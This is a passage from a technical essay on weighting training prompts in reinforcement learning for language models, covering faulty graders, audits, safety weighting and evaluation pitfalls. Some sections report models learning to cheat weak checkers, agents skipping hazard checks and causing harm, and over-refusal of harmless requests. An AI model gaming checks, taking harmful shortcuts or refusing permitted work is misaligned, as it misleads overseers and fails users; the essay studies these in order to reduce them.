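### When the low score is the grader's fault

As models improve, a larger share of the prompts they fail are faulty. In *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. They first thought that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had got several of them wrong. But when they checked with the experts who had supplied the problems, the experts found subtle mistakes in their own solutions, and each time the model's answer matched the corrected one. The model's final score was 49 out of 50.

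Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, measured the same effect on six physics benchmarks. On four of them, physicists reviewed questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. For the three benchmarks drawn from public exercises and exams, the physicists blamed the question, the reference answer or the grading program in 148 of 152 cases, and the model in four. One program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6P/18, an equal expression. Most of the failures the physicists reviewed in the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts, were also the benchmark's fault.

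These proportions come from test sets and very strong models, so they won't carry over to a small model's training data. But faulty prompts will still make up a growing share of the failures as the model improves. Suppose 200 of 10,000 training prompts are faulty in a way that makes every response fail. Early in training, the model might fail every attempt at 3,000 prompts, of which 7 per cent are faulty. Later it might fail every attempt at only 400, of which half are faulty. A prioritarian objective that worked well early in training can therefore end up giving its extra weight mostly to faulty prompts.

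### What rewards alone cannot reveal

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that faulty prompts cannot, in general, be identified from the training data alone. Any training run is consistent with two possibilities, one in which every accepted response is right and another in which some are wrong. The checker gives the same rewards in both cases, so the prompts, responses and gradients are also the same. No rule that uses only this record can tell the two cases apart, including any rule that computes priority weights from pass rates.

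Any remedy therefore needs either new information about correctness or an assumption about what faulty prompts look like. Four invented prompts show how the usual remedies differ. The model does badly on all of them, and the last column gives a stronger model's measured pass rate.

| Prompt | What is true of it | Model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest problem | Sound and learnable | 0.05 | 0.60 |
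| Question in Amharic | Sound, but both models know little Amharic | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Pill problem | Wrong reference answer | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coding task | Tests accept a program that memorises the test cases | 0.04 | 0.70 |

Logarithmic weights would be 20, 33, 50 and 25. The pill problem would get the largest weight, and the one prompt the model is well placed to learn would get the smallest.

### Excess loss

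Excess loss is the model's loss minus a reference model's loss. Weighting prompts by excess loss assumes that there is nothing to gain on a prompt where the reference model can't do better. If loss is one minus the pass rate and the stronger model is the reference, the excess losses are 0.55 for the contest problem, 0.01 for the Amharic question, −0.02 for the pill problem and 0.66 for the coding task.

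The best-known use of the idea is *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023), a method for setting how much text from each source to include in pretraining.

1. Train a small reference model on the existing mix of sources.
2. Train a second small model with group DRO, raising a source's weight according to its excess loss instead of its loss. Negative values count as zero.
3. Average the weights over that run and use them as the mix for a much larger model.

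Ordinary group DRO would have favoured whichever source is hardest to predict, even if the difficulty comes only from randomness. Xie and colleagues reported that an 8-billion-parameter model trained on DoReMi's mix gained 6.5 points in average accuracy and reached the old accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps. Later, however, *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of choosing a mix, including DoReMi, and found that none consistently beat sampling every source equally. Both results come from pretraining and concern sources of text rather than single prompts.

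Excess loss handles the contest problem and the pill problem correctly. It gives too little weight to the Amharic question, because it can't distinguish an unsolvable prompt from a solvable one that the reference model also handles badly. It therefore gives little weight to users whom every existing model serves poorly, though they may have the strongest claim to priority. The coding task gets the most weight, because excess loss counts the stronger model's success at cheating as room for improvement. A reference model that has memorised wrong labels causes the same problem, so developers should compute the reference model's losses on examples it was not trained on.

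### Outlier-robust DRO

Another approach assumes that faulty prompts have the highest losses. Zhai, Dan and colleagues proposed it in *DORO* (2021), after finding that outliers made DRO unstable and inaccurate. In each batch, the method discards a small, fixed share of examples with the highest losses and applies DRO to the rest. Their experiments used classifiers rather than language models.

Discarding the worst quarter of the four prompts removes the pill problem, and the Amharic question then gets priority, as it should. Discarding the worst half removes the Amharic question too. The method works only if the discarded share is about right, and the developer has to guess that share. If 3 per cent of the prompts are faulty and the developer discards 1 per cent, DRO concentrates on the faulty prompts that remain. If the developer discards 5 per cent, the method also removes the sound prompts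 that the model handles worst. The coding task is not discarded in either case, because accepted cheating lowers a prompt's loss.

### Filtering to intermediate pass rates

Filtering goes further and drops every prompt whose success rate is outside a middle band. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* samples 16 responses to each prompt and keeps the prompt only if the share of correct responses is inside the band, continuing until the batch is full. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on prompts with success rates between 0.3 and 0.7 averaged 30.1 per cent on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 26.3 without a filter. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the averages were 41.8 with the filter and 39.6 without.

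Dropping hard prompts alone did not produce the gain. Filters that removed only prompts with low pass rates averaged 23.8 to 25.9 per cent, below training with no filter, and so did filters that removed only easy prompts. Differences of a point or two mean little, since one benchmark is so small that a single answer moves its score by 3.3 points. Still, the results do not support the common practice of discarding hard prompts and keeping easy ones.

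Filtering by pass rate to deal with faulty prompts reverses the priority, because it favours prompts the model already handles better. A prompt with a pass rate of 0.1 has a 1.7 per cent chance of scoring between 0.3 and 0.7 in a group of 16, while one with a pass rate of 0.5 has a 92 per cent chance, so the filter uses the second prompt 54 times as often. It excludes all four prompts in the table, sound and faulty alike. If the model starts to cheat on the coding task and its measured pass rate rises to 0.5, the filter will then select that prompt.

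An online filter retests prompts as the model improves, so a hard prompt can return once related training has raised its pass rate. Filtering the dataset once, before training, removes that prompt for good, which can be a real loss. Zhu and colleagues got their model to solve new problems by training on a set with an initial pass rate below 0.2, under the usual lower limit. *Beyond Variance* (2026) trained on only two prompts, repeated to fill each batch. Pairing an easy prompt with a hard one gave better results than using two prompts chosen for their varied rewards, provided the algorithm put extra weight on rare successes and rare failures. Two prompts are a very small basis for a general rule, but the result counts against the view that only prompts with intermediate pass rates are useful.

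Adding hints can make prompts with no successes usable for training. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds hints to such prompts during training and leaves the reward unchanged, so that some responses succeed and the model can learn from the prompt. A developer could also use hints as a rough test of whether a prompt is solvable, as long as the hint doesn't reveal the reference answer. If it does, the model will be marked correct on the pill problem just for repeating 41.

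### Caps on the weights

A cap on weight limits how much harm any one prompt can do, and it works without having to identify which prompts are faulty. Prompt-GDRO, from *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, clips each bin's score and also caps the resulting weight.

In the earlier mix of prompts at 0.01 and 0.5, capping the weight at 5 reduces the share of the total that goes to wrong responses from 34 to 10 per cent. It also leaves the hard prompts, sound or not, with only 15 per cent of the weight they would otherwise have had. Every prompt still gets some weight under a cap, but the cap removes priority among the worst. With a cap of 5 and a logarithmic g, for example, a prompt at 0.01 counts no more than one at 0.2.

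I would use a cap in every run because it has little downside and protects against faults nobody has thought of, but it doesn't replace looking for faults.

### Auditing the lowest-scoring prompts

Only an audit adds information about correctness. Developers can use the priority weights to decide which prompts to audit first, since an error does the most damage on the prompts with the most weight.

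1. Draw a random sample from the prompts with the highest weights, including some that earn occasional rewards and some that earn none.
2. Have someone qualified solve each prompt before seeing the reference answer. The mistakes in *TheoPhysEval* were in solutions by experts who knew their problems well.
3. Read the rewarded responses as well as the rejected ones. Rejected responses reveal wrong reference answers and strict graders, while rewarded ones reveal lenient checks and lucky guesses.
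4. Decide whether the fault lies with the model, the grader or the prompt, and repair the prompt if possible.

Faulty prompts should be repaired where possible, because a badly written prompt can still express a legitimate need. Ansari and colleagues removed 86 of 202 questions from their set for Humanity's Last Exam. On CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 condensed-matter problems, they repaired 29 by correcting solutions or stating missing assumptions, and had to drop only one.

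If a sample of 50 low-scoring prompts contains no faulty ones, the developer can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 6 per cent of all the low-scoring prompts are faulty. If the sample contains many, someone should check the rest before the developer applies steep weights.

Developers need to audit accepted responses throughout training to catch prompts on which the model has already learned to cheat, because these prompts no longer have low scores. Moya and colleagues tested this on a task in which the model had to replace a string of digits but the checker tested only the last two. After ordinary GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4 per cent of responses, but only 2.2 per cent were correct. Their method audits some of the accepted responses and adds a correction that makes the errors it finds less likely, while leaving the growth in total reward unchanged to a first approximation.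 When it audited a quarter of the accepted responses, 95.2 per cent of responses were correct, compared with 97.2 per cent when it audited all of them. Every error in this task was of the same simple kind, so a partial audit was bound to find it, and more varied errors would need more audits.

When the budget is limited, the errors to fix first are those that the model repeats across many prompts. Li, Pandey and Chen compared two ways of repairing their checker that removed the same number of errors, and the resulting models differed by up to 38 points in true accuracy.

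Auditors also abandon prompts when nobody on the team can judge them. Ansari and colleagues reviewed only 56 of the 70 problems in another benchmark because they lacked the people and expertise for the rest. In the table, the Amharic question is the most likely to go unread. A developer who treats unaudited prompts as faulty will again neglect the users the model serves worst. Part of the audit budget should therefore go to hiring people who can read those prompts.

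A second checker is a cheaper partial substitute. If it also passes 2 per cent of wrong answers and its mistakes are unrelated to the first checker's, then at a true pass rate of 0.01, rewarding only answers that both checkers pass reduces the share of rewards that go to wrong answers from 66 to 4 per cent. Two language models acting as checkers will often make the same mistakes, so the real improvement will be smaller.

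I would therefore raise a prompt's weight only after a person or a trusted second check has confirmed that at least one rewarded response to it is correct. Until then, the prompt should keep its ordinary weight and get more samples or hints. This rule delays priority for hard prompts, and a prompt keeps its ordinary weight indefinitely only if nobody ever finds a right answer to it.

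## Weighting for safety and severe failures

A low pass rate doesn't make a prompt dangerous. A model that fails at most limericks harms nobody, but one that gives a lethal drug dose once in ten thousand answers may kill someone. For safety, a developer needs to know the expected harm from each type of prompt, which is the product of how common that type is, how often the model fails on it, and how much harm a failure does.

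The table uses invented figures for four types of prompt. The developer can train on only one type next, and the failure rates show the effect of training on each. For the weapons requests, a failure means the model gives useful help.

| Prompt type | Requests a day | Failure rate | Harm per failure | Harm per request now | Harm prevented a day | Gain in log success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
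| Drug doses | 100,000 | 1% → 0.8% | 10 | 0.1 | 2,000 | 0.002 |
| Legal questions in Amharic | 1,000 | 90% → 85% | 5 | 4.5 | 250 | 0.41 |
| Help with biological weapons | 10 | 0.1% → 0.08% | 100,000 | 100 | 200 | 0.0002 |
| Limericks | 50,000 | 30% → 20% | 0.01 | 0.003 | 50 | 0.13 |

A developer who minimises expected harm trains on drug doses. A prioritarian sum of log success rates that counts each type once favours the Amharic questions. A worst-case rule based on harm per request favours the weapons requests. The plain average of success rates favours limericks, where the failure rate falls by ten points.

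These choices depend on how the developer sets up the figures. If help with a weapon did more than ten times as much harm as the table assumes, expected harm would also favour the weapons requests. A prioritarian sum would favour them too if its score were the negative of the harm per request and it used an exponential g at any temperature.

When failures vary in severity, prioritarians also have a reason to care about the shape of g that they lacked when answers were only right or wrong. Suppose one failure takes a user's well-being from 81 to 64 and another takes it from 81 to 0. The second does 4.8 times as much harm, but with the square root as g it counts nine times as much. Concern for final outcomes therefore supports weighting severe failures more than in proportion to their harm, however often the model succeeds on the prompt.

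### Measuring how often and how badly a model fails

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, measured the rate and severity of failures separately on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. They compared OpenAI models trained to refuse unsafe requests with models trained to give as much help as the safety policy allows. In a controlled comparison, training models to help within the policy slightly raised the failure rate on openly malicious requests, but the additional failures were probably less severe. Judged only by the failure rate on these requests, this training would have looked worse than training models to refuse.

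A developer can also make the reverse mistake of counting the chance of harm twice, by multiplying it into grades that already include it. On prompts about biological risks, 42.7 per cent of the unsafe responses from the refusal-trained model o3 were graded as posing moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking. These grades combine the severity of a response with the chance that real harm follows. The shares don't measure expected harm, because they leave out how many responses were unsafe.

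*Safe for Whom?* (2025) rates likelihood and severity on separate seven-point scales, and rates likelihood for a particular user. For example, advice to take on a large debt gets the highest likelihood rating if the user has no income. These ratings are useful for sorting prompts, but multiplying them doesn't give the expected harm, because a rating of 6 need not mean twice the likelihood of a 3. *SHARP* (2026) uses three language models to score the severity of each response from 0 to 1, then summarises the scores with statistics that emphasise the worst cases.

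Rare failures are hard to observe. At a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, a developer needs about 3,000 responses for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes a more efficient way to estimate the probability of harmful outputs.

### Training on the lowest-scoring part of a batch

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) adapts CVaR, the average over the worst cases, to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The method, RA-RLHF, has three steps in each round.

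1. Draw a batch of prompts and sample one response to each.
2. Score each response with a reward model, and subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model.
3. Keep the lowest-scoring responses and update the model on those alone.

Training uses the whole batch of responses at first, then keeps a steadily smaller share until it reaches a chosen fraction, such as the worst 20 out of 100. This delay gives the model enough successful responses to learn from. For the same reason, training starts from a model already fine-tuned on good examples.

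RA-RLHF mainly weights across prompts, because it compares responses to different prompts. But with only one response per prompt, it can't distinguish a hard prompt from an easy one that happened to get a bad response.

The tests used GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, and GPT-J, with 6 billion, both far weaker than current models. The models had to continue film reviews positively or internet text without toxic language. The table gives average rewards from single runs. The worst prompts are those whose own text scored lowest.

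| Task and model | RLHF, worst prompts | RA-RLHF, worst prompts | RLHF, all prompts | RA-RLHF, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-J | −1.51 | −1.11 | 1.01 | 1.24 |
| Toxic language, GPT-2 | 2.44 | 2.83 | 4.29 | 4.58 |

Both reward averages rose despite the extra attention to bad cases. But RA-RLHF's perplexity on good text was higher than ordinary RLHF's (23.0 against 22.1 for GPT-J), meaning it predicted such text slightly less well. Keeping a smaller share of each batch increased both reward and perplexity, so part of the gain may come from optimizing the model harder for reward rather than from choosing the right prompts. The film task is also a weak test of safety, because turning a scathing review into praise doesn't prevent harm.

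### One model with an adjustable level of caution

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* describes RA-RLHF as if it ranked several responses to the same prompt. The paper's own method does rank responses this way, so it weights the responses to each prompt differently. As shown earlier, this does not necessarily favour prompts the model handles badly.

The method uses a second, small network to predict a cut-off score for each prompt, instead of directly selecting the lowest scores. If the developer wants to improve the worst share α of responses, the objective is the cut-off minus 1/α times the average shortfall below it. At the best cut-off, this equals the CVaR. The language model also receives α as an input, so users can choose how cautious it is without retraining.

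When the researchers trained a separate model for each α, this objective beat RA-RLHF's selection in most cases. The single adjustable model did slightly worse than the separate ones. On a test of harmful answers, the adjustable model averaged 8.54 on the worst fifth of responses, compared with 8.58 for an RA-RLHF model trained for that share and 5.57 for one trained for the worst nine tenths. The main experiments used a model with 70 million parameters, but the paper also reports tests on models with up to 8 billion.

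More cautious training did not clearly worsen results in that test. The RA-RLHF model trained for the worst tenth scored 9.14 on the worst four fifths, better than the 8.74 of the model trained for the worst nine tenths. On film reviews the order was reversed, but the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. The paper gives no rule for choosing α and notes that other fields that use CVaR have no generally accepted rule either.

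### When a shortcut usually works

An agent that can delete files or send payments may do severe harm while carrying out a harmless request. *TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks with a hidden hazard that the agent can discover only by checking first. Checking slightly lowers the reward every time, while skipping the check usually works but occasionally causes a disaster, so skipping it can give a higher average reward.

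Their method, tail-aware post-training (TAP), assigns different weights to responses to the same prompt. It standardises the rewards in each group of G responses, as GRPO does, and gives each response a share w proportional to exp(−2z), where z is its standardised reward. The response's advantage is 1 − Gw. This amounts to maximising the expected value of a concave function of the reward, as in the ex post view, except that the scale depends on the group.

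Here is an invented group of eight.

| Response | Number | Reward | GRPO advantage | TAP advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the check, causes harm | 1 | −5 | −2.6 | −6.9 |
| Skips the check, succeeds | 5 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.98 |
| Checks first, succeeds | 2 | 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.98 |

The six responses that skip the check add up to −0.6 under GRPO and −2.0 under TAP, so TAP discourages skipping about three times as strongly. A larger penalty for harm would hardly change GRPO's figures, because the standard deviation grows with it.

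When no response in the group is harmful, TAP can penalise checking more than GRPO does. If six responses skip the check and earn 1 while two check and earn 0.8, each response that checks gets an advantage of −1.7 under GRPO and −2.9 under TAP. TAP therefore needs harmful responses to appear often. For two of their benchmarks, Dong and colleagues included the hazard in 40 per cent of training episodes instead of the 10 per cent expected in use, and adjusted the weights to compensate.

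The table shows the percentage of episodes with a hazard that ended in harm on SafeTask, their benchmark of 1,295 business tasks. The cautious prompt told the untrained model to check before changing or deleting data, and the constrained version of GRPO had a limit on the harm rate.

| Model | Before training | Cautious prompt | GRPO | GRPO with constraint | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.6 | 85.5 | 99.7 | 99.1 | 66.5 |
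| OLMo-3-7B | 84.8 | 80.0 | 99.3 | 97.2 | 81.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78.9 | 70.5 | 99.0 | 96.8 | 56.9 |

GRPO made every model more dangerous, and multiplying its penalties by eight still left harm rates at 94 to 96 per cent. TAP did much better, but more than half of the hazardous episodes still ended in harm. For OLMo, the cautious prompt worked slightly better than TAP. On another benchmark, TAP reduced Qwen's harm rate from 31 per cent to zero by teaching it to ask for permission almost every time.

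On SafeTask, the models still completed 94 to 99 per cent of tasks without a hazard, at most five points less than with GRPO, so they didn't achieve this by giving up on tasks. However, Gemma's accuracy at recognising that none of its tools suited a request fell from 50.8 to 37.5 per cent on one set of questions, while GRPO raised it to 54.2.

### Finding failures too rare to sample

TAP can only learn from harmful responses that the model produces, and these become rarer as training succeeds. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) introduces RePULSe, which trains a second model to find these responses. RePULSe also applies its weights across responses to a single prompt.

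The second model learns to produce each response in proportion to its probability under the main model multiplied by exp(−βr), where r is the reward and β sets the emphasis on bad responses. Suppose the main model gives a response with a reward of −5 one time in a thousand, and one with a reward of 5 the rest of the time. With β = 1, the ideal second model would produce the bad response 96 per cent of the time. Training then lowers the main model's probability of the responses found this way, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning.

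Zhao and colleagues first tested RePULSe on a case small enough to calculate exactly, with one prompt and two-token responses. Ordinary methods quickly reduced the probability of offensive words but then made little further progress, while RePULSe kept reducing it at almost the same average reward.

They then tested language models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters. Among settings with few bad outputs, RePULSe gave a better combination of average reward and bad-output probability, even though it updated the main model half as often for the same number of samples. This result depends on training for long enough. When they relaxed the penalty for moving away from the starting model, training took longer to converge, and ordinary methods with twice as many updates did much better than RePULSe.

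The method also creates a model that specialises in bad responses, which could be dangerous if it leaked. The search covers only responses to prompts the developer already has, so it can't find a dangerous type of request missing from the dataset.

### Expected harm, minimum standards and priority

Minimising expected harm has the simplest justification, because it prevents more total harm than any other rule if the estimates are right. Its main drawback is that it can neglect small groups with high failure rates, such as the Amharic speakers in the first table. The estimates are also least reliable for the rarest and most severe failures.

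Some methods that appear to control expected harm let safe answers cancel out dangerous ones. Safe RLHF, an influential 2023 method, trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then keeps the average harm score below a limit. Very safe responses get negative harm scores, which lower the average. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one response scores −10 and another scores 5. The average of −2.5 satisfies a limit of zero, but the second response is still unsafe. The paper's method counts negative scores as zero, so the second response is still penalized.

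When Alpaca-7B, an older open model, was fine-tuned with negative scores set to zero, GPT-4 judged 72 per cent of its responses safe, compared with 51 per cent for Safe RLHF. Its helpfulness score rose by 1.0 with this method and fell by 0.7 with Safe RLHF. The method needed no priority weights, because setting negative scores to zero only stops extreme caution on one prompt from offsetting danger on another.

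Peng and colleagues present the method as a constraint on every prompt, which brings it close to the sufficientist rule. The best argument for such a minimum is that it sets the same standard for everyone, and an auditor can check it for each group. If we capped the failure rate at 5 per cent for every type in the first table where a failure does at least one unit of harm, training would focus on the Amharic questions, the only type above the cap. The weapons requests would need a separate, much stricter cap.

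The minimum causes problems when the model can't reach it. Training may then focus entirely on one type, or the model may fall short anyway, as Peng and colleagues' model did on 28 per cent of responses, as judged by GPT-4. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) limits only the average, arguing that constraining every possible response makes optimisation brittle. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) objects that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets even its average limit, and aims for one that holds with high probability.

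A minimum standard for safety alone also encourages over-refusal, since a model that refuses everything passes. If a right answer to a drug-dose question is worth 2 units, refusing all the drug-dose questions in the first table would prevent 0.1 units of harm per request but lose almost 2 units of benefit. Refusing every request for help with a biological weapon would prevent 100 units of harm per request and lose very little benefit.

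Yuan and colleagues' results suggest that much refusal adds no safety. In their controlled comparison, human reviewers rated 90 per cent of responses safe after the newer training and 87 per cent after refusal training. They found the newer model more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30 per cent. The newer training's reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, both between 0 and 1. A full but dangerous answer scores 1 × 0 = 0, while a bare refusal might score 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 and a safe partial answer 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. Because no answer can score below zero, the reward can't distinguish a serious violation from a catastrophic one.

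Priority weights have the advantage of still rewarding improvement for badly served people after a group reaches the minimum, or when the minimum is out of reach. But a failure rate doesn't measure severity, so the weights alone can favour fixing bad limericks over fixing wrong drug doses. They are most useful for comparing failures of similar severity that affect different people.

A sensible combination starts with a strict limit on failures so severe that no number of good answers could make up for them. Expected harm can guide the rest of training, with extra weight for groups of users who are clearly worse served. Throughout, the developer should count refusing a harmless request as a failure.

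### Safety in languages with little training data

Someone who writes only in Amharic can't switch to a language the model handles better. If most of the safety training is in English, that person may get worse advice about self-harm, medicines or domestic violence. A high failure rate on Amharic prompts would then identify people the model serves badly, unlike a high failure rate on olympiad problems. The low accuracy on Amharic in Marchenko and Somov's test suggests such a gap, although detecting toxic comments is a different skill from giving safe advice.

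Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 1 per cent of 10,000 English questions about self-harm and 12 per cent of 200 Amharic ones. Halving the failure rate would prevent 50 unsafe answers in English or 12 in Amharic. If both improvements take the same effort, improving the English answers reduces expected harm more.

A logarithmic g would not change that decision. The success rates are 0.99 and 0.88, so the Amharic questions get only 1.125 times the weight of the English ones, and ε would have to exceed 12 to reverse the choice. Power functions give little priority to the worst-handled prompts when every success rate is close to 1. The 1 − p weight is better suited to rare failures because it is proportional to the failure rate. Decugis and colleagues tested this weight on software repairs. Here it gives the Amharic questions twelve times the weight of the English ones, so halving the Amharic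 failure rate counts for 2.9 times as much as halving the English one.

Malicious requests need different treatment. If the model helps with weapons when asked in Amharic, anyone could be harmed, and an attacker who speaks only English can translate the request. The current number of such requests in a language is a poor guide to the risk, because attackers will move to whichever language works. Since adversaries choose the mix of prompts, a worst-case rule makes sense here, and the limit on failures should be equally strict in every language.

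The developer could meet that limit by making the model refuse more in Amharic, but the people refused would be the same ones who already get the worst answers. For each language, the developer should therefore measure how often the model refuses harmless questions as well as how often it answers dangerous ones.

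## Checking what was gained and what was lost

After training a model with priority weights, a developer needs to know whether it improved more on the prompts it had handled badly than it would have in an ordinary run, and how much performance it lost on other prompts. Much of the work of checking this is done before training.

1. Set aside evaluation prompts that training will not use, and assign them to groups such as languages or subjects.
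2. Sample two sets of responses from the starting model. Use the first to sort the prompts by pass rate and the second as the baseline.
3. Train one model with priority weights and another with the average objective, from the same starting model and with the same amount of tuning.
4. Score both models on every evaluation prompt, with the same number of responses and the same length limit.
5. Report how many prompts rose and fell, and by how much, for each group and each starting level, as well as the mean.

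### The selection trap

The second step prevents an error that can make any training method look prioritarian. Suppose every prompt has a true pass rate of 0.5 and the developer draws eight responses to each. About 14 per cent of the prompts will have at most two correct responses, with an average measured pass rate of 0.22. If the developer labels these the worst-handled prompts and measures them again, their average will rise to about 0.5, a gain of 28 points without any training. The prompts with at least six correct responses will meanwhile fall from 0.78 to 0.5, which can look like a loss caused by improving the worst-handled prompts.

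The remedy is to select prompts using one set of responses and measure them using another. In the example, the second set averages 0.5 both before and after training, so nothing appears to change. Zhou (2026) did this in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, sorting prompts with 256 responses from the starting model and leaving those responses out of the evaluation.

Single prompts need a stricter test. Suppose none of 256 responses to a prompt was right before training and c of 256 were right afterwards. If the pass rate had not changed, each right response would have been equally likely to come before or after training, so the chance that all c came after is roughly 1 in 2^c. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Suqin Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives this test. A newly solved prompt needs at least five right responses for the gain to be significant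 at the 5 per cent level. Likewise, a prompt with no right responses after training must have had at least five before it for the loss to be significant.

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, shows how easily noise can be confused with real losses. On a set of 1,060 competition problems, a starting model solved 27 problems exactly once in 128 attempts. Of those 27, one model trained from it never solved 44 per cent, and another never solved 59 per cent. But even if training changes nothing, a problem with a true pass rate of 1/128 has a 37 per cent chance of going unsolved in another 128 attempts, so chance could explain most of the 44 per cent.

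Other losses are clearly real. The same starting model solved each of two problems from the 2024 AIME in 14 of 128 attempts. One of the trained models solved the first in 105 of 128 attempts and the second in none. If its pass rate on the second problem had stayed the same, the chance of failing all 128 attempts would have been below one in a million.

### A fair comparison run

A method often looks better because its developers tried more settings for it. Suppose a developer tries nine settings of a new method and three of the old one, all equally good, and measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point. The best score among the nine will on average be about 0.6 points higher than the best among the three. The developer should therefore try the same number of settings for each method and choose among them on different prompts from those in the final report.

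The comparison run should also be allowed to stop early. Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B on olympiad problems with GRPO for 1,000 steps and measured a pass@1 of 25.0 per cent and a pass@256 of 68.4 per cent on a diagnostic set of 3,000 other problems. Stopping at step 300 gave the same pass@1 and a pass@256 of 70.2 per cent. Zhou's method reached a pass@256 of 73.2 per cent, so early stopping alone closed more than a third of the gap between the full GRPO run and that method, though these are single runs.

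Limits on response length can distort the comparison between a trained model and its starting model. On one set of 1,000 problems, Yang found that DeepScaleR-1.5B gained 19.1 points in pass@1 over its starting model with a limit of 8,000 tokens, but only 7.6 points with a limit of 32,000. The 8,000-token limit cut off 31 per cent of the starting model's responses and 12 per cent of the trained model's.

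Under a fixed budget, adding prompts usually helps more than adding responses to each prompt, because extra responses don't reduce the error that comes from which prompts the developer happened to pick. Yang calculates that a test with 4,000 prompts and 128 responses to each would detect one particular small loss 88 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for 1,000 prompts and 512 responses to each.

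### Comparing runs without choosing g

Developers who disagree about g can sometimes agree on which run is better. They sort each run's pass rates from lowest to highest, then compute running totals. Here run A has pass rates of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, and run B has 0.3, 0.55 and 0.8.

| Prompts counted | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Lowest two | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| All three | 1.70 | 1.65 |

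If one run were ahead in every row, every increasing, concave g would rank it higher. Economists call this condition generalised Lorenz dominance. The result holds because any such g can be built by adding up functions that rise in a straight line to some threshold t and then stay flat. For n prompts, the sum of min(s, t) is the minimum, over j from 0 to n, of the total of the lowest j scores plus (n − j) × t. Higher running totals can't lower that minimum for any t.

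The totals in the table cross, so the choice between A and B depends on g. A has the higher mean (0.567 against 0.550), but B has the higher sum of logarithms (−2.02 against −2.23). With Atkinson's power functions, B scores higher when ε is above about 0.37, so the developers only have to agree on whether ε should be above or below that figure.

Sorting prompts by their measured pass rates brings back the selection trap, because noise makes the totals for the lowest-scoring prompts too low. A developer can instead sort the prompts by one set of responses and total their scores on a second set. These totals err on the high side, because the first set doesn't order the prompts perfectly. On average, the true totals lie between these and the totals from a single set.

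Running totals also don't show which prompts' scores changed. Two runs can have the same sorted list of scores but do well on quite different users' prompts, so the results for each group are still needed alongside the comparison.

### Sharpening and the pass@k crossover

Pass@k is the average of an increasing, concave function of the pass rate. In the example, model A has the higher pass@1, but model B has the higher pass@2, by 0.756 to 0.730. If one model leads at one k and the other leads at a larger k, their running totals must cross.

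Reinforcement learning often produces such a crossover between a trained model and its starting point. The usual explanation is sharpening, in which training concentrates probability on responses the model already tends to give. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* describes the result as polarisation, in which the model moves towards certain success on some prompts and becomes less likely to succeed on others.

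Crossovers do occur, but they are smaller and less common than they appear in published curves. Yang tested nine public models at ordinary length limits and found no statistically supported crossover after correcting for the number of tests. In a controlled experiment, Yang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with four versions of GRPO and measured them on 3,000 new problems. One version gained 23 points at pass@1. All four fell behind the starting model at around 200 attempts per problem, and after 4,096 attempts they had solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than it had, though only one of the four crossovers passed the strictest test. A model trained by supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead of the starting model throughout and solved 24 more problems by the end.

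Yang traces the crossovers to the 2 or 3 per cent of prompts that the starting model solved at least once and the trained model never did. The crossover disappears when those prompts are removed, but at the largest k it has to, because only those prompts can put the trained model behind the starting model. Better evidence comes from retesting one trained model on 22 such prompts, 13 of which were still unsolved after 4,352 attempts each. The trained models also tended to repeat one wrong answer on such prompts, which suggests that training had strengthened a mistake.

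How much these losses matter depends on g and on the user. If g is the square root, a fall from 0.01 to 0 on one prompt cancels a rise from 0.81 to 1 on another. But for someone who asks once, the chance of a right answer falls by 1 percentage point on the first prompt and rises by 19 on the second. I would give large-k losses much weight only where users can run many attempts and check them.

Two proposed remedies treat the hardest prompts in opposite ways. Zhou's method stops training on prompts for which none of eight responses from the starting model was right, and keeps the model close to its starting point on them. Its pass@256 averaged 73.0 per cent over three runs, against 68.3 with GRPO and 69.1 before training. Suqin Yuan and colleagues trained only on prompts with no right response in the current group, and also raised pass@256 above the starting level on two hard benchmarks. Both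 results would make sense if hard prompts suffer mainly from updates made on other prompts, which both methods limit. Zhou's supporting counts are unreliable, though, because the paper reports that GRPO lost 654 rarely solved prompts out of a test set of 3,000, but only 201 prompts of all kinds.

### A model in which every gain has a price

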